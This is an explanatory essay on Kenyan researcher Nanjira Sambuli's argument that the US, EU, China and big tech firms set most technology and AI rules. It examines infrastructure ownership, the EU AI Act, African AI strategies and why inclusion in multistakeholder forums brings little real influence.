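# Nanjira Sambuli on who sets the global rules for technology and AI

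## Nanjira Sambuli and the ways global technology rules are made

Nanjira Sambuli is a Kenyan researcher based in Nairobi who studies digital technology and how governments, companies and international bodies govern it. She argues that a few powers, chiefly the United States, the European Union, China and the largest technology firms, set most of the rules for digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). African countries tend to be invited late or given little influence over the result.

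She has made the case in short pieces and spoken remarks, mostly for think tanks and conferences. The main ones are:

- 5 April 2021: Carnegie Council's *Africa, Artificial Intelligence, & Ethics* (2021), a panel at a New York institute for ethics in international affairs. She asks how a US company could answer to the citizens of a country where it has no registration.
- 19 April 2021: Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), the transcript of a session she co-chaired for the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence. She separates having young people in the room from giving them a say in the decision.
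- 12 July 2021: Sambuli (2021), in *New Scholar Spotlight*, looks back on her career as a long dispute with simple stories about technology.
- 15 September 2021: Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), her most systematic piece, gives five reasons why forums that promise inclusion fall short of it.
- 9 June 2022: Sambuli (2022), in *Africa is a strategic techno-geopolitical theatre*, moves from forums to the cables, data centres and platforms that foreign powers and firms supply.
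- 24 May 2023: *Why US Tech Giants Need Africa*, written with Nate D.F. Allen, takes up the problems American platforms must deal with if they want to grow on the continent, according to the summary on Project Syndicate's *Nanjira Sambuli* page.
- Undated: Mary Center's *African countries are caught in the middle in the geopolitical tech debate*, an interview at the University of Copenhagen, adds an obstacle on the African side. Sambuli says it is hard to get even three of the continent's 54 countries to share a position.
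- After August 2024: MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* includes her short answer to a survey of experts, on why agreement about AI standards is partly an appearance.
- April 2025, by the date in They Say / I Blog's *AI for all* (2026): a TED talk, released as a podcast in February 2026, in which Sambuli (2026), in *What ancestral intelligence can teach us about AI*, offers an alternative drawn from African traditions.

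In September 2021, Sambuli listed China among the countries that supposedly global forums usually leave out. Nine months later, she counted it among the powers competing to wire Africa. The two claims are compatible, since a country can be left out of the forums and still supply the equipment, but they mean that which countries count as "the powerful" depends on the kind of rule at issue.

### Her career, and what it lets her see

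By 2015 Sambuli, a mathematician by training, was leading research on governance and technology at iHub, a Nairobi centre for technology start-ups. re:publica's *Nanjira Sambuli*, a speaker profile from that year, also credits her with work on Umati, a project that monitored dangerous speech online. That background is relevant to her complaint in April 2021 that platforms used the same recommendation systems everywhere, and that in places like Myanmar they made bad situations worse. She added that training a machine on English is different from training it on the thousands of languages people speak in regions like hers.

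She went on to lead campaigns for equal internet access at the World Wide Web Foundation, an advocacy group co-founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. The Ford Foundation's profile *Nanjira Sambuli* mentions another of her campaigns, #SayNoToManels, against all-male panels in Kenya. She asks in much of her later writing why winning a place on the panel changes so little.

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Sambuli to his High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which was to propose ways for governments, companies and others to work together on digital technology. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) lists 20 members. Africa had three (from Botswana, Kenya and Rwanda), as many as the United States, but the Americans included a vice president of Google and Melinda Gates, who co-chaired the panel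 with Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba. Donors paid for the secretariat. All members served in a personal capacity, so Sambuli had no mandate from Kenya.

The panel reported in June 2019. A year later Guterres issued a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* traces back to that report. The report therefore had some influence, but neither document was binding on states or companies. Sambuli writes that she "pushed to diversify the narratives" on the panel, but she does not say which passages changed as a result.

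In 2021 she joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank separate from the Carnegie Council. PMAC's conference profile, *Nanjira Sambuli*, lists her there first as a fellow and then as a nonresident scholar. Her research for the Endowment includes a study of cybersecurity in the digital financial systems of about nine African countries. In spring 2021 she also co-chaired the Congress's online speaker series with Michael Møller, a former head of the UN's Geneva office. As moderator, she repeatedly raised the question of power. When Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, proposed an international AI agency modeled on the one for atomic energy, she asked who would hold power in it.

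She therefore criticises a kind of forum that she has joined and helped to run. Her Carnegie Council profile also lists advisory work for the World Economic Forum, whose Davos meeting she has named as a place where the bigger players retreat to make the real decisions. Members of such forums are well placed to notice who framed the questions and whose remarks went no further than the minutes, which final reports seldom record.

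There are also reasons to treat Sambuli's account with caution. She knows advisory panels and conferences, where organisers choose the guests, better than treaty talks or standards committees, and she may overstate how much those panels and conferences shape the rules. She partly concedes this: on the panel of 5 April 2021 she said African policymakers had "a bit more muscle" in trade negotiations. She has also long worked to widen participation, and people who do that work tend to find exclusion where they look. She argues that participants can hardly stray far from their funders' interests, yet she holds a post at an American think tank and a fellowship from an American foundation. If these ties have any effect, though, they should make her criticism milder. Her testimony is strongest on what happens in the meetings themselves, but a participant cannot tell from memory whether inviting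 different people would have produced a different rule.

### Four kinds of rule

People in this debate use "rules" for at least four things, which bind in different ways.

Binding law is the most familiar way to make technology rules. For example, EU legislators passed the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, and regulators can penalise companies that break it. Only EU institutions had a vote on the text.

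A technical standard is a specification that lets products work together or pass a common test. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which Sambuli calls the Internet Task Force, publishes the protocols that computers use to exchange data online. No court enforces these protocols, but manufacturers usually follow them because a device built without them cannot connect to anything.

Soft law consists of principles, codes, standards and pledges that guide conduct but that nobody can enforce in court. Technical standards also fit this definition, but they deserve separate treatment because the market enforces them. The New Delhi AI Impact Declaration, from India's 2026 AI summit, is ordinary soft law. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that the declaration's focus on sovereignty and access to AI was widely welcomed, but faults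 it for setting up no way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments. Sambuli, writing for the Carnegie Council in 2021, put the number of soft-law mechanisms in technology at around 600.

The last kind is a company's own terms of service. Sambuli gives an example from the war in Ukraine, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, made an exception to its hate-speech policy that let users in selected countries post violent "political expression" against Russian officials. No parliament debated the exception, and no other company had to agree to it. Such a decision can matter more to people who use the platform every day than a declaration their government has signed.

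How much say outsiders can have varies greatly across the four ways of making rules. Anyone with the time and expertise can join the Internet Engineering Task Force's discussions, at least on paper, but nobody outside a company can help write its terms of service. A complaint that Africa has "no voice" in the rules is therefore too general unless it is clear which rules it refers to.

Sambuli groups such different things together because she sees technology as political. MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether international codes and standards on responsible AI were aligned enough for global companies to apply them, and 72% of respondents disagreed. Sambuli neither agreed nor disagreed. She wrote that the many initiatives look like alignment at a glance but involve fierce geopolitical competition, because "the technological is political". Another panelist, Simon Chesterman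 of the National University of Singapore, pointed out that standards bodies routinely use words such as fairness, safety and transparency without agreed definitions. This supports Sambuli's view, because whoever defines those words makes a political choice inside a technical document.

### Multilateral and multistakeholder rule-making

States make multilateral rules by negotiating with one another, as they do at the United Nations. In multistakeholder rule-making, companies, civil society groups and international organisations take part alongside governments. The *Introduction* to the UN panel's report, which the European internet forum EuroDIG put online for comment, treats multistakeholder rule-making as a necessary complement to multilateral rule-making.

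Both forms are used for AI. A General Assembly resolution created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, Rein Tammsaar lists four priorities of member states, including closing gaps in capacity. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in Geneva on 2 July 2026, is multistakeholder. Its forty members come from government, business and international organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency made up of states, launched the commission, so a multistakeholder body can operate within an intergovernmental one.

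The multistakeholder model earned its reputation in work on the internet's technical infrastructure. In Sambuli's account, it often worked well there because the objectives were narrow. Engineers from rival firms may dislike each other's proposals, but they all want data to arrive, and they can test whether it does. Organisers then applied the model to ethics, rights and development, where, as she puts it, participants bring different political and ideological paradigms, and they can't settle those differences with a test.

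The engineers' association IEEE, which sets technical standards, made the same move. Its procedures had developed around electrical engineering, but it was now helping to define ethical design. Clara Neppel of IEEE said in Digital Watch's *Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the association's Ethically Aligned Design initiative set out to produce standards covering social as well as technical questions, along with a system of ethical certification.

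Sambuli draws this contrast a little too sharply. If the technological is political, as she later wrote, then the early internet standards were political too, and some of the apparent agreement on them may be due to who was absent. But a weaker version of her claim still holds, which is that parties agree more easily when they share a goal and can check the result.

People disagree about whether multilateral or multistakeholder forums serve African countries better. Sambuli reports that many states left out of multistakeholder forums would prefer the multilateral route, partly because their diplomats already know how it works and partly because they see it as more legitimate. She adds that only states have the authority to implement and enforce any agreement. Eileen Donahoe of Stanford University took nearly the opposite view at a session Sambuli moderated in April 2021. According to the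 Carnegie Council transcript, Donahoe said that multilateralism "is no longer going to cut it" and that AI governance without civil society has a democratic deficit. Cordel Green, who heads Jamaica's broadcasting regulator, pointed to the distribution of Covid vaccines as a sign that the multilateral system was failing.

Donahoe's objection has force in Africa, because a government that has a seat does not necessarily represent its citizens. Sambuli's 2022 essay is scathing about African governments that use technology laws to control people online. She ultimately wants both forms, and says that how to fit them together is the unsolved problem. She comes closest to a formula in her closing words at the April session, where she describes governance that "goes beyond governments but is enforced by governments".

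### "Rule-taker" and Sambuli's own words

Commentators often call a country in the position she describes a rule-taker, meaning it must follow rules it had little part in writing. Norway, a standard example from outside this debate, applies much of the EU's single-market law without a vote in the EU. Norway is rich and chose this arrangement, so a country can be a rule-taker without being poor or coerced.

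The word does not appear in Sambuli's 2021 article on forums, her 2022 essay or the Copenhagen interview. She did not use it on the panel of 5 April 2021 either. According to the Carnegie Council transcript, she described regions like hers there as "usually left behind and decided for". That phrase is broader, because a region can suffer from a decision that was never a rule, such as a company's choice not to hire moderators who read Swahili, and because "left behind" also refers to neglect. Later in the discussion she spoke of "half-baked solutions" that arrive from elsewhere, or from a strategy paper, without much context.

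After 2021, Sambuli's metaphors involve more parties than "rule-taker", which suggests one rule-maker and one state that receives the rules. She now describes several powers competing to write the rules, and a state that may itself be part of its citizens' problem. In the 2022 essay, she calls African citizens "pawns on the global chess board", whom both the great powers and their own governments can sacrifice. In the interview for the Mary Center, she describes African countries as "caught in the middle", like grass under two fighting bulls, because they need Chinese equipment and American investment and do not want to pick a side.

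Another objection to the label, which applies only partly to her own phrasing, is that African states also shape the rules. Chatham House's *Africa Aware* (2026) introduces a discussion with Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and Neema Lugangira of the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance by stating that African states are "not merely adopters of digital norms" and are shaping regulation in data protection and cybersecurity. Some evidence supports this. A Carnegie Endowment tracker of African technology laws and policies holds more than 1,000 data points across 55 governance regimes. The African Union's Malabo Convention covers cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions and data protection in one treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no other cybersecurity convention combines all four.

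The number of laws a country has passed does not settle whether it is a "rule-taker", because a statute copied from a foreign model counts the same as one drafted from scratch, and authority at home does not bring influence over rules that apply abroad. But the objection is right that a country is a rule-taker only in relation to a particular rule. Kenya can regulate mobile money within its borders, while Kenyans on Facebook must follow speech rules that Meta wrote in California.

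## How rules written elsewhere come to bind African countries

Most African countries depend on foreign money and equipment to get people online. In a June 2022 essay on the consequences of this dependence, Sambuli describes a "great game" in which rival powers could carve the continent into technological spheres of influence. In her examples, foreign governments gain a say over African rules by funding infrastructure and offering ready-made policies, and foreign companies do so by owning cables, data centres and platforms.

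### Funding, templates and ownership

When Sambuli wrote, China, the EU and the United States were all promising to pay for digital projects in Africa. China had the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of its Belt and Road Initiative. The EU had Global Gateway, and the United States had Build Back Better World, which the G7 countries relaunched later that month as the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment. The Chinese programme is still active. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists it among the ways China promotes its own approach to AI governance.

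Sambuli names these programmes but not their conditions. This is the weakest part of her case, because funding becomes a rule mainly through its conditions. A lender might, for instance, insist on suppliers from its own country, whose equipment would then determine technical choices for years. Her essay cites no such contract. A government can refuse the money, but it then has to find other funds or leave people offline. The citizens who would use the network have no direct say in either decision.

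A policy template is a foreign law or system that a government adapts instead of designing its own. The African Union (AU) wants a digital single market, with one set of rules for online business across the continent, and the EU offers help based on its experience building one. India promotes India Stack, its linked public systems for digital identity, payments and data sharing. No African parliament has to accept either model, so templates are easier to refuse than infrastructure. But drafting a law from scratch takes experts, and a template that comes with advisers is cheaper.

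Sambuli's criticism of templates also applies to those from other African countries. At the Carnegie Council panel in April 2021, she criticised "almost a fetish" for administrative systems that supposedly work everywhere, and said that a success in Rwanda might not carry over to Burkina Faso.

Sambuli worries most about rules that arrive through ownership of infrastructure. Google's undersea cable Equiano runs more than 12,000 km along West Africa and began carrying data in 2022. The other big cable, 2Africa, was still under construction when she wrote, but the companies behind it have since finished its core. Its design includes 21 landings in 16 African countries, according to Computer Weekly. Sambuli also warned that the Chinese company Huawei could come to dominate the data centres behind government services. Tanner reports in *Google Cloud launches new AI development initiatives for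 Africa* that Google has moved further into the same business, with new cloud infrastructure and an AI lab for Africa.

The conditions here are commercial. Meta promises in *2Africa* that local internet providers will get capacity "on a fair and equitable basis" at open-access landing stations, but this is only a company's promise, and the page includes no test of fairness. A government can refuse a cable permission to land, but individual users can't choose which cable carries their messages.

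The division into rival spheres is also less clear in the ownership of 2Africa, a subsea cable in which American, Chinese and African companies are partners. Developing Telecoms' *Meta completes core of 2Africa subsea cable* lists the members of the Meta-led consortium, which include Telecom Egypt, CMI (the international arm of China Mobile) and a subsidiary of the South African group MTN.

### Meta's decisions during the war in Ukraine

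Sambuli's main example of a company making rules by itself is Meta's conduct after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, The Intercept (2022) reported that Facebook would temporarily allow previously banned praise of the Azov Battalion, a far-right unit of the Ukrainian National Guard. Two days later, Meta began allowing some calls for violence against Vladimir Putin and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Columbia Journalism Review.

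The public learned of that change only in March, when Reuters saw a company memo. Barrett (2022) reported in *Facebook users in Ukraine can now post ‘Death to Putin’* that users in certain countries could also call for violence against Russia and its military. The following month, The Intercept reviewed internal documents showing that Meta also let users in Ukraine demand the "explicit removal" of Russians from Ukraine and Belarus. Meta would normally delete such demands as calls to exclude people by national origin.

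Meta then partly retreated. Russian authorities called its activities "extremist", and Meta said it would no longer let users call for the deaths of heads of state. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said that only users in Ukraine could call for violence against Russians, and only in the context of the invasion. Sambuli's summary, written in June, omits this retreat.

The full story supports Sambuli on the main point, since Meta wrote and rewrote the limits of political speech for several countries within weeks, and no legislature was involved. Meta did respond to outside pressure, but that pressure came from a major power and the international press, and Sambuli's claim is that these companies are least accountable outside Western capitals.

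In this episode, Meta and Google had restricted what people could do on their platforms. She infers that a political decision by either company could reach much further in Africa, where they are also likely to supply the underlying internet connection. If a country lost a cable, every app there might slow down or stop, so switching to another app, as people can when they lose access to Facebook, might not help.

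Sambuli's warning is reasonable, but she gives no case of Google or Meta restricting a cable for political reasons. Meta would have to reckon with its partners in 2Africa, which include African operators and a Chinese state company. Her worry fits Equiano better, because Google leads that project. She also doesn't mention that the US government might make that decision, since Google and Meta have to obey US sanctions.

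### What African governments can bargain with

At the 2021 panel, Sambuli asked how a US company could be "accountable to the citizens of a country that they are not registered in". Registration gives courts a local entity to summon and tax offices one to bill. That same year, Nigeria began a seven-month block on Twitter, which Allen and Sambuli (2023) discuss in their article on American technology companies, republished by IPS Journal. Nigeria lifted the block after Twitter agreed to open a local office, pay taxes and cooperate with national security agencies. A local office and a tax bill make a company easier to hold to account, but cooperation with security agencies may mainly help a government watch its critics.

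A country may struggle to enforce its law even against a company within the law's reach. The cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which collects biometric data to identify people, broke Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act several times, according to research by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska summarised in *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025). The researchers also found that Kenyan institutions had trouble enforcing the law, particularly over the processing and deletion of data. Corinne Momal-Vanian of the Kofi Annan Foundation, who spoke on the panel with Sambuli, thought no government could solve this problem alone, because some companies have more money than the states trying to regulate them.

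The article with Allen implies that African countries have more bargaining power than the 2022 essay suggests. It argues that the growth of the American technology industry depends on African customers. Just over a third of Africa's 1.4 billion people were online in 2023, and the population may reach 2.5 billion by 2050. No single supplier dominates either. Chinese companies lead in telecoms hardware and American ones in software and search, while African financial technology companies are growing fast. The Chinese company Transsion makes nearly half of Africa's smartphones and sells some for as little as $20, compared with $799 for an iPhone 14.

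A government that can buy from several suppliers can ask each for better terms. In her Mary Center interview, Sambuli recommends a similar approach, "strategic pragmatism", in place of loyalty to one side. Kenya, for example, could not easily side against China, because it relies on telecoms towers that Chinese companies helped build over two or three decades. She also mentions that African countries supply minerals the next wave of technology will need. These might be another source of leverage, but she is more concerned with forced labour and the damage mining does to nearby communities.

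This bargaining power has limits. Much of it depends on customers who are not online yet, and it belongs to dozens of governments that seldom agree on a position. In one example from the article, Facebook for years ignored criminal groups that used its platform to lure Africans into domestic servitude, and it acted only when Apple, another American company, threatened to remove Facebook's apps from the App Store.

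The article is less convincing on data localisation, which means requiring companies to store data in the country it comes from. African governments widely support it and the big technology companies oppose it. Allen and Sambuli concede that it can be expensive and that governments could abuse it, but in response they cite studies from Nigeria and Kenya in which keeping internet traffic local cut prices and delays. Those studies are about the path data takes between networks, so they don't show that a law about where companies store data would have the same benefits.

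### The Brussels effect and the EU AI Act

European rules can reach Africa without any cable or loan through the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company may apply the EU's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than several, so its African users live under rules that no African legislature considered. Or a government may copy the rules into its own law, in which case its legislature at least votes on them.

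Sambuli warned in the MIT Sloan Management Review panel survey that apparent agreement on AI standards hides geopolitical competition. A government choosing which standards to adopt may therefore mistake one bloc's preference for a global standard. Another panelist, Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki, thought other regions might imitate the EU's AI rules but doubted that the United States or China would fully comply with them. If he is right, the Brussels effect will be strongest in countries with less power to resist it.

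Even companies that must obey the EU's AI Act have found it hard to prepare for. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act*, 20% of a panel of experts agreed that organisations would be ready for the Act's requirements as they took effect over the following 12 months, and 47% disagreed. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed it would take most of a decade to work out what the Act means for real products.

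The EU has since postponed the most demanding part. Most rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. The EU Council gave the law final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, roughly the period the survey asked about.

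The delay came partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The postponement is awkward for any country that modelled its law on the Act, because the EU changed the timetable to solve European problems, and the country would have to amend its own law to match.

### What African AI strategies copy and what they add

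The AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Yilma and Wodajo, legal scholars at Leeds and ETH Zurich, argue that much of its text follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. Some of the strategy's drafters had met with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that March, partly to inform the strategy. The strategy cites the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples of best practice elsewhere that African AI governance will consider. The Canadian text was a bill that never became law, and Britain had not formally introduced any such regulation.

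Yilma and Wodajo think haste was partly to blame. The AU did most of the drafting between April and July 2024, because it wanted a common African position for UN negotiations that year. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then the head of the AU Commission, called the strategy and a companion text "advocacy instruments". The AU therefore borrowed foreign language partly to influence a global agreement, which complicates the charge of copying. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the effort had much effect on the agreement.

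The AU adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took about ten years to get enough ratifications to take effect. In the meantime, many member states passed laws inspired directly by European ones. Yilma and Wodajo expect governments to look to Europe on AI too, even with a continental text.

National strategies show more local choice, mostly about what to use AI for. Munga and Quansah (2025), in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, counted 15 national AI strategies and policies by September 2025. Kenya tied its priorities to its existing development plans. Egypt chose uses of AI based on the technology's maturity, social benefit and financial return. Ethiopia and Senegal emphasized local languages. At a ministerial meeting in Kigali, participants warned one another against "copy-pasting" policy.

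Few African governments have moved from setting priorities for AI to writing enforceable rules. Yilma and Wodajo found bills only in Morocco and Ethiopia. The Ethiopian draft borrows the EU's central idea of sorting AI systems by risk and prohibiting some of them. It also adds a series of criminal penalties and gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which helps the police with crimes involving AI and develops and markets its own AI products. The regulator would therefore compete with the companies it regulates. Local additions like these can make a borrowed framework work quite differently, which is not necessarily an improvement.

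### Borrowing, choice and repression

A rule's foreign origin does not make it good or bad. Kenya's data protection law closely follows the EU's, and it gave Kenyans a legal basis for challenging Worldcoin. Borrowing rules saves time, and companies that already comply with a rule in Europe have less excuse for ignoring it elsewhere. On the 2021 panel, Momal-Vanian argued for looking at European examples. But she said a European expert had told her that the drafters of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, held back from stricter rules partly because governments elsewhere might copy them to silence critics.

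That fear is close to Sambuli's own view of many African governments. In her 2022 essay, she attacks taxes on digital transactions and cybersecurity laws that punish people for "insulting" presidents, calling this approach "lazy and outdated". She also fears that partnerships with Chinese technology companies could help governments repress their citizens. Sambuli does not blame outsiders for all the rules that harm Africans, and these examples are evidence against doing so, since African governments chose to write most of these rules themselves.

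Some scholars object that accounts like hers give African states too little credit. Cai and Guan deny that the Global South is a "passive rule-taker" and say it has "limited but meaningful agency". Governments can, for example, adapt foreign principles to local institutions or negotiate through bodies such as the AU. Both researchers work in China, one of the powers competing for influence, and their argument suits a government that presents itself as a partner of developing countries. But their own figures show why they call the agency limited, as Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total.

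Egypt's response to Uber's purchase of its rival Careem is a better example of agency than the number of strategies. Egypt's competition authority imposed limits on pricing and closer oversight of data. It changed the terms of a deal between two foreign companies, which goes further than choosing between suppliers, though it didn't write the rules of the market. Junck (2026), in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present*, cites the case but points out that the merger still concentrated power in ways that could hurt drivers.

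Outside pressure can also work through an African government. RightsCon, a large annual conference on digital rights, was due to meet in Zambia in May 2026 but was cancelled after reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government. If the reports are right, China used Zambia's authority over its own territory to keep people from meeting there to discuss digital rights. Sambuli's description of citizens whom both foreign powers and their own leaders can sacrifice fits this case better than a simple contrast between rule-makers and rule-takers.

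## Why an invitation to a multistakeholder forum often gives little influence

In her September 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, Sambuli discusses people who get into a meeting and still change nothing, a problem less visible than being shut out by a cancelled conference. She argues that forums on technology invite too narrow a group, cost too much to attend, follow their funders' interests, often can't enforce what they agree, and have no settled relationship with negotiations between states.

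A group that overcomes one of these obstacles may fail at the next. A hypothetical organisation with four staff in Kisumu, in western Kenya, records calls to violence that social media platforms' automated filters miss in Dholuo, a language with several million speakers. The organisation wants companies to test their filters in every language in which they sell advertising.

### Who gets invited

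Organisers typically look for participants from international organisations, governments, companies and civil society groups. Sambuli thinks filling these categories can become "a box-ticking exercise". Organisers may call a forum global when all the governments taking part are Western. The companies tend to be the biggest technology firms, although smaller ones may know a particular market better. The civil society groups are usually large international organisations with offices in capital cities.

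The result is often tokenistic inclusion, which means inviting people so that a process looks representative, without giving them influence over its agenda or outcome. Sambuli doesn't use the term in her article, but Cordel Green, the Jamaican regulator, used a similar one at the session she moderated in April 2021. According to the Carnegie Council transcript, he said one has to ask, "Is it tokenism or real involvement in decision making?" Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) similarly complains that people often measure inclusion by representation instead of by the power to set the agenda.

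The UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy, is a good test of how much invitations matter, because anyone can register. *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021) analysed registrations from 2006 to 2019. Attendance grew, and women's share rose from about 30% to 42%. But from 2015 on, only about 5% of participants came from the least developed countries, a UN category that covers most of Africa, though not Kenya. The researchers call these findings provisional, because the registration forms changed over the years and the UN did not share its records of who turned up. Still, if so few people from the poorest countries take part in a meeting that is open to all, inviting more of them won't be enough.

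The hypothetical Kisumu group would probably lose its place at an invitation-only forum to an international organisation with an office in Nairobi. But suppose the organisers want a local voice and invite the Kisumu group.

### Who can afford to take part

Sambuli's next point is that small organisations and poorer countries may lack the time, money or staff to accept. Attendance at the Internet Governance Forum supports her. Estherhuysen (2025), in *From fellow travellers to active drivers*, a study for the Kenyan policy network KICTANet, gives the share of participants from each region, on site except in 2020:

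| Year | Host | Africa | Western Europe and Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Berlin | 10% | 55% |
| 2020 | Online only | 15% | 35% |
| 2021 | Katowice, Poland | 19% | 23% |
| 2022 | Addis Ababa | 44% | 21% |
| 2023 | Kyoto | 8% | 20% |

The African share of attendees fell from 44% to 8% when the forum moved from Ethiopia to Japan. Africans submitted about 16% of the session proposals for Kyoto, twice their share of attendees, so they did not lack interest. In 2021 Poland worked hard to arrange visas and travel money, and the pandemic kept many Europeans and North Americans at home. Air fares don't seem to explain everything, though, since the African share was only 15% at the 2020 meeting, which was held online.

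Estherhuysen's survey had only 22 respondents, all able to answer in English, and they named cost as by far the biggest barrier. The forum has a travel fund, but applicants must come from a least developed country, a landlocked developing country, a small island state or an economy in transition. Kenya is none of these, so by those criteria the Kisumu group could not apply.

A larger survey suggests that forums on AI are no easier to reach. Gálvez Callirgos (2025) surveyed 85 organisations in *Pathways to Inclusion*, mostly in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Only 22 had worked through multistakeholder forums and 8 through international negotiations. The main barriers were a lack of money, a lack of technical expertise and not knowing which opportunities existed. Nearly half of the organisations had more than 50 staff, so participation is probably even lower among four-person groups.

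Sambuli adds that there are too many initiatives to follow, and that just working out which to join can be a full-time job. She gives no source for her figure of around 600 soft-law mechanisms, but it almost certainly comes from a count by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University. They discussed it in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), an interview dated two months before her article.

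*Soft law 2.0* summarises a project that counted 634 soft-law "programs" on AI, published between 2001 and 2019. Most were documents, including 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles and 60 standards, and only 21 were partnerships. About 18% applied only inside the organisation that wrote them, as Google's AI principles do. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that alliances of governments, companies and nonprofits created 21% of the programs, or about 130.

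The figure of 600 is therefore a poor guide to how many forums a group might have to attend. It is also incomplete, because it covers only AI and stops in 2019. But her argument holds even if the number is 130, since four people could not follow that many initiatives either.

### Who pays and sets the agenda

Whoever convenes a forum chooses its issues and whom to approach. Sambuli also asks who pays the participants. If one company funds both the governments and the civil society groups in a forum, the participants may look diverse while "all pushing the same line". She names no forum where this happened, which makes the accusation hard to check.

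Estherhuysen's interviews offer evidence of a milder problem. Global networks often pay for African groups to attend the Internet Governance Forum, and most survey respondents welcomed the help. In return, the groups generally have to join activities the network has organised or prioritised, which may not be what matters most at home. This funding takes up a group's time without necessarily changing its opinions. A group can instead propose its own session, but many applicants find the selection process hard to understand, and it is hard to raise money for the trip without a speaking or organising role.

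Africans have had a good share of seats on the advisory group that plans the forum, with 66 of its 324 members since 2006, including 16 from civil society. Several people told Estherhuysen that these members had little effect on the agenda. They said much of the work happens in informal cliques that mostly leave Africans out, and that African members weren't sure whether they should promote regional concerns at a global event. The forum's secretariat disagrees and describes most of the African members as active contributors. The printed programme supports the secretariat's view to some extent, since digital inclusion and human rights appear regularly among the themes. But most of the people Estherhuysen consulted felt speakers from richer countries dominated the discussion itself. At Kyoto, only 3 of the 31 listed high-level speakers were African, and none was from civil society.

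In her closing remarks on the April 2021 panel, published by the Carnegie Council, Sambuli also said that the agenda for talks about AI should include harms "as they are happening today" as well as those that might come later. Her example was facial recognition, which she said had done damage even under supposedly functioning governments.

The early AI summits gave her some reason to complain. According to the Global Network Initiative, the summits at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul and Paris focused on the risks of the most advanced models, safety research and AI in the public interest. The New Delhi summit of February 2026, the first in the Global South, gave more attention to access and local needs. The choice of host seems to affect the agenda as well as the attendance. Her demand leaves room for addressing later risks, which could hurt Kenyans as much as anyone, but the two compete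 for time at a short summit.

In the hypothetical case, an international network pays for one person from Kisumu to attend. Its session is on AI-written election propaganda, so she speaks about that. She mentions the Dholuo filters in her last minute, and the moderator thanks her for sharing an important perspective.

### Whether a forum can decide anything

Sambuli complains that organisers often leave it unclear whether a forum only gives advice or can enforce decisions. Her example is the Internet Governance Forum, which she says many people regard as "a mere talking shop". Powerful governments and companies lose little by ignoring such a body. They can take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the result they want (forum-shopping), or settle it at a more exclusive gathering such as Davos.

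The UN set up the Internet Governance Forum for discussion and never gave it the power to make binding decisions. In December 2025, after the twenty-year review of the summit process that created the forum, the UN General Assembly made it permanent. Before that, its mandate had to be renewed periodically, most recently for ten years. The forum's future is now more secure, but still no one has to act on what participants say there.

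The forum's supporters reply that discussion is useful in itself. APC, an international network of civil society groups, calls the forum a "pressure relief valve" that lets people with opposing views meet in a mostly respectful setting. Estherhuysen's respondents valued the contacts and knowledge they gained. One credited Ethiopia's hosting of the forum in 2022 for the country's AI policy framework and data protection law, though Ethiopia might have passed the law anyway. A 2024 evaluation that Estherhuysen cites gives a more practical example, the spread in Africa of internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to one another.

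Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, suggests judging a forum by whether it makes authoritative decisions or has an effective link to a body that does, rather than by whether it has binding power. A purely advisory meeting can pass this test if a regulator has to answer its recommendations. The Internet Governance Forum has no such link, so its influence depends on participants taking ideas home and finding someone with power who will listen.

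Sambuli makes an exception for narrow technical standards, and Malcolm notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force judges contributions on merit, whether they come from a professor or a teenager. But technical bodies have barriers too. Calandro, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, wrote in 2015 that African governments took little part in AfriNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses on the continent, partly because many officials lacked the technical background.

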